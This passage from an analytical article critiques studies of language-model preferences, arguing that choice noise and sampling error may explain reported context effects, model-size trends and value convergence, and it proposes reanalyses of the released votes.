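Sampling error also contributes. Suppose each fitted utility has a standard error of 0.1, which is plausible for the 980 votes that each outcome receives in each context. Even if nothing changed between contexts, the largest ratio between two outcomes with utilities of 1 would typically be 1.4 times the smallest. For two outcomes with utilities of 0.3, it would typically be 2.9 times the smallest. Error probably can't explain the whole median, but it could explain many of the largest shifts, which tend to involve outcomes worth about as much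 as "no change". Ignoring the sign also makes an outcome that goes from slightly good to equally bad appear unchanged.

The project page by Trhlik and colleagues describes the 2.47 both as the ratio of two utilities, as the paper does, and as the exponential of their difference. A noise change common to both utilities cancels in the ratio but not in the exponential. Readers can use the released code and fitted utilities to check which formula produced the published figure.

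### The same experiments without reasoning

To check that reasoning didn't cause the context effects, Trhlik and colleagues repeated part of each experiment with an immediate answer. The first line of the prompt still named the writing task, but the closing line no longer asked for a post or an essay.

| | With reasoning | Immediate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, Llama 70B: same answer in both orders | 81.6% | 87.7% |
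| Countries, Llama 70B: significant cells | 22 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Outcomes, Qwen3 30B: significant rank comparisons | 29.4% | 18.8% |
| Outcomes, Qwen3 30B: average rank correlation | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Outcomes, Qwen3 30B: median shift in exchange rates | 2.33 | 1.36 |

The paper's own table lists 2.47 in the last row, but that is the average for all five models. Qwen's figure is 2.33.

Asking for immediate answers had opposite effects in the two experiments. For countries, immediate answers were more consistent and revealed more differences between contexts, as we would expect if reasoning had added noise that hid real differences. But the largest increase, from 2 significant cells out of 10 to 9, was for life expectancy, the question least likely to involve values. For outcomes, immediate answers made the contexts look more alike. Less sampling error, a smaller change in preferences, or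 the weaker prompt could each explain part of the fall in exchange rate shifts. The experiments also used different models, so this difference may reflect how each model reasons.

Context still affected rankings in both experiments, so reasoning can't be the only source of these effects. How much exchange rates typically change depends heavily on how the model answers.

### Rereading the findings on larger models

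The same questions apply to the trends that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger language models. Their greater decisiveness can't show that these models' preferences are more complete, because it could come from lower noise instead of wider utility gaps.

The researchers also found that larger models produced fewer cycles, such as picking A over M, M over B and B over A. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle in three sampled choices was below 1%. This is not independent evidence of more coherent preferences, because choice noise can produce cycles even when the utilities are transitive. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a noise scale of 1, the probability of a cycle is 13%. Doubling the noise raises it to 21%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce.

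Noise affects even how accurately fitted utilities predict majority choices. It doesn't change the true majority, but researchers see only the majority of 20 answers. If noise lowers a choice rate from 73% to 62%, the chance that most of the 20 answers favor the wrong option rises from under 1% to about 9%. Some of the improvement in accuracy with model size could therefore come from more reliable answers.

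Mazeika and colleagues also report that larger models have more similar utilities, based on two measures. The first is cosine similarity. If a change in choice noise scales all of a model's fitted utilities by the same factor, it affects this measure only through sampling error. That effect can still be large. Suppose that every language model had the same true utilities. If the fitted utilities of large models had a variance of 1, plus an error variance of 0.02, two large models would have a similarity of about 0.98. If small models were four times as noisy, with the same error variance, their similarity would be only about 0.76. Similarity would therefore rise with model size even though all the models had the same values.

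The second measure is the standard deviation between the utilities of models with similar capabilities, which falls as capability rises. If the utilities are in units of noise, this fall is better evidence of convergence, because lower noise stretches all the fitted gaps and so should increase the differences between models. If the researchers standardised each model's utilities first, the measure has the same weakness as cosine similarity. In either case, splitting each model's answers in half and comparing the two fits would show how far sampling error has lowered the measured similarity.

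The exchange rates, including GPT-4o's rate of about 10 Christian lives to one atheist life, are less affected by noise because a change in noise common to all choices cancels out. But noise can still affect which rates appear in the paper, because Mazeika and colleagues exclude a good if its fitted curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. Doubling the noise halves all the utilities and divides this error by four. A curve with an error of 0.16 would then have an error of 0.04, and the good would be included even though the curve fits no better relative to the size of the utilities. Unequal noise and order effects could also distort the rates.

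Mazeika and colleagues ran a much narrower test of context than Trhlik and colleagues did. They placed the usual question after long logs of unrelated programming work, and the fitted utilities of seven outcomes barely changed as the logs grew. The test measured the size of the changes and not only correlations, so it is also some evidence that noise stayed constant. But the programming work gave the model no reason to approach the choice differently, whereas a Reddit post might.

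### Preference tests in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, includes a section on task preferences in its welfare assessment. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that section, Anthropic had its models choose between two tasks at a time, drawn from a set of 3,600 synthetic tasks. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted which tasks the models preferred. Mythos Preview's preferences had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model tested. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involve more agency, meaning complexity and autonomous exploration.

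Differences in noise could produce both of these comparisons between models. Random answers weaken the correlation between measured preferences and anything else. Suppose two models have the same slight preference for agency, with a true correlation of 0.05. If 40% of the variance in measured preferences is real in the first model and 80% is real in the second, with the rest being noise, the observed correlations would be 0.032 and 0.045. With 3,600 independent tasks, the threshold for significance is about 0.033, so only the second model would seem to have the preference.

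A reversed preference is harder to explain by a change in noise. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* describes a similar test in the system card for Claude Opus 4, where the model weakly preferred easier tasks. If Mythos Preview prefers harder tasks, noise can't account for the reversal, although the two tests may have used different tasks. In a later card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 prefers more creative and narrative tasks than Opus 4.8 does. A noise change common to all tasks wouldn't favor one type over another.

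Trhlik and colleagues cite the Mythos Preview card as early evidence that pairwise preferences change substantially with who asks and how, though only in one family of models and a narrow set of questions about welfare. The strength of that evidence, like that of their own study, depends on whether the order of the preferences changed or only how consistently the model expressed them.

### What the released votes could settle

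Trhlik and colleagues have released their votes, reasoning texts, fitted utilities and code, so other researchers can test most of these explanations without collecting new data. The next table lists the main claims and the analysis each one needs.

| Claim | Current standing | Analysis that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| The broad ranking of outcomes is similar across contexts | Stands | None needed for the five contexts tested |
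| Some outcomes change rank between contexts | Stands for the wording used | Several wordings of each context |
| Models lean further south in the vlog context | Stands, most clearly for the models that already favored the South | The reasons given in the models' texts |
| Country preferences differ in 37% of cells | The answers differ, but not always the preferences | A likelihood test with a noise scale for each context |
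| Exchange rates shift 2.47-fold | The size is uncertain | Other reference outcomes, and an allowance for sampling error |
| Larger models have more complete preferences | Choices can't decide | A measure of preference other than choice |
| The values of larger models converge | Plausible, but possibly overstated | A correction for unreliable answers |

For the country votes, the likelihood test would fit one set of utilities per question, with a separate noise scale and order effect for each context. With 15 countries and five contexts, it has 52 degrees of freedom for each model and question. Unlike the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, it doesn't depend on which country is listed first, and it estimates the change in noise. For the outcomes, researchers could run the test twice, once with equal spreads and once with a separate spread for each outcome. A rejection in both versions would be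 strong evidence that relative utilities changed.

Claude's Reddit answers are the best place to start because its consistency fell most there. If a single scaling factor near 0.5 accounts for the difference between its country utilities in the Reddit and neutral contexts, most of the apparent change is either noise or a uniform weakening of preference. The democracy question could then help distinguish these explanations, because its answer is largely factual. If its fitted gaps shrank by the same factor as those for vibes and culture, noise would be the more likely cause. If they stayed the same while the others shrank, Claude probably cared less about the questions of taste, or found them harder to answer consistently, when writing for Reddit.
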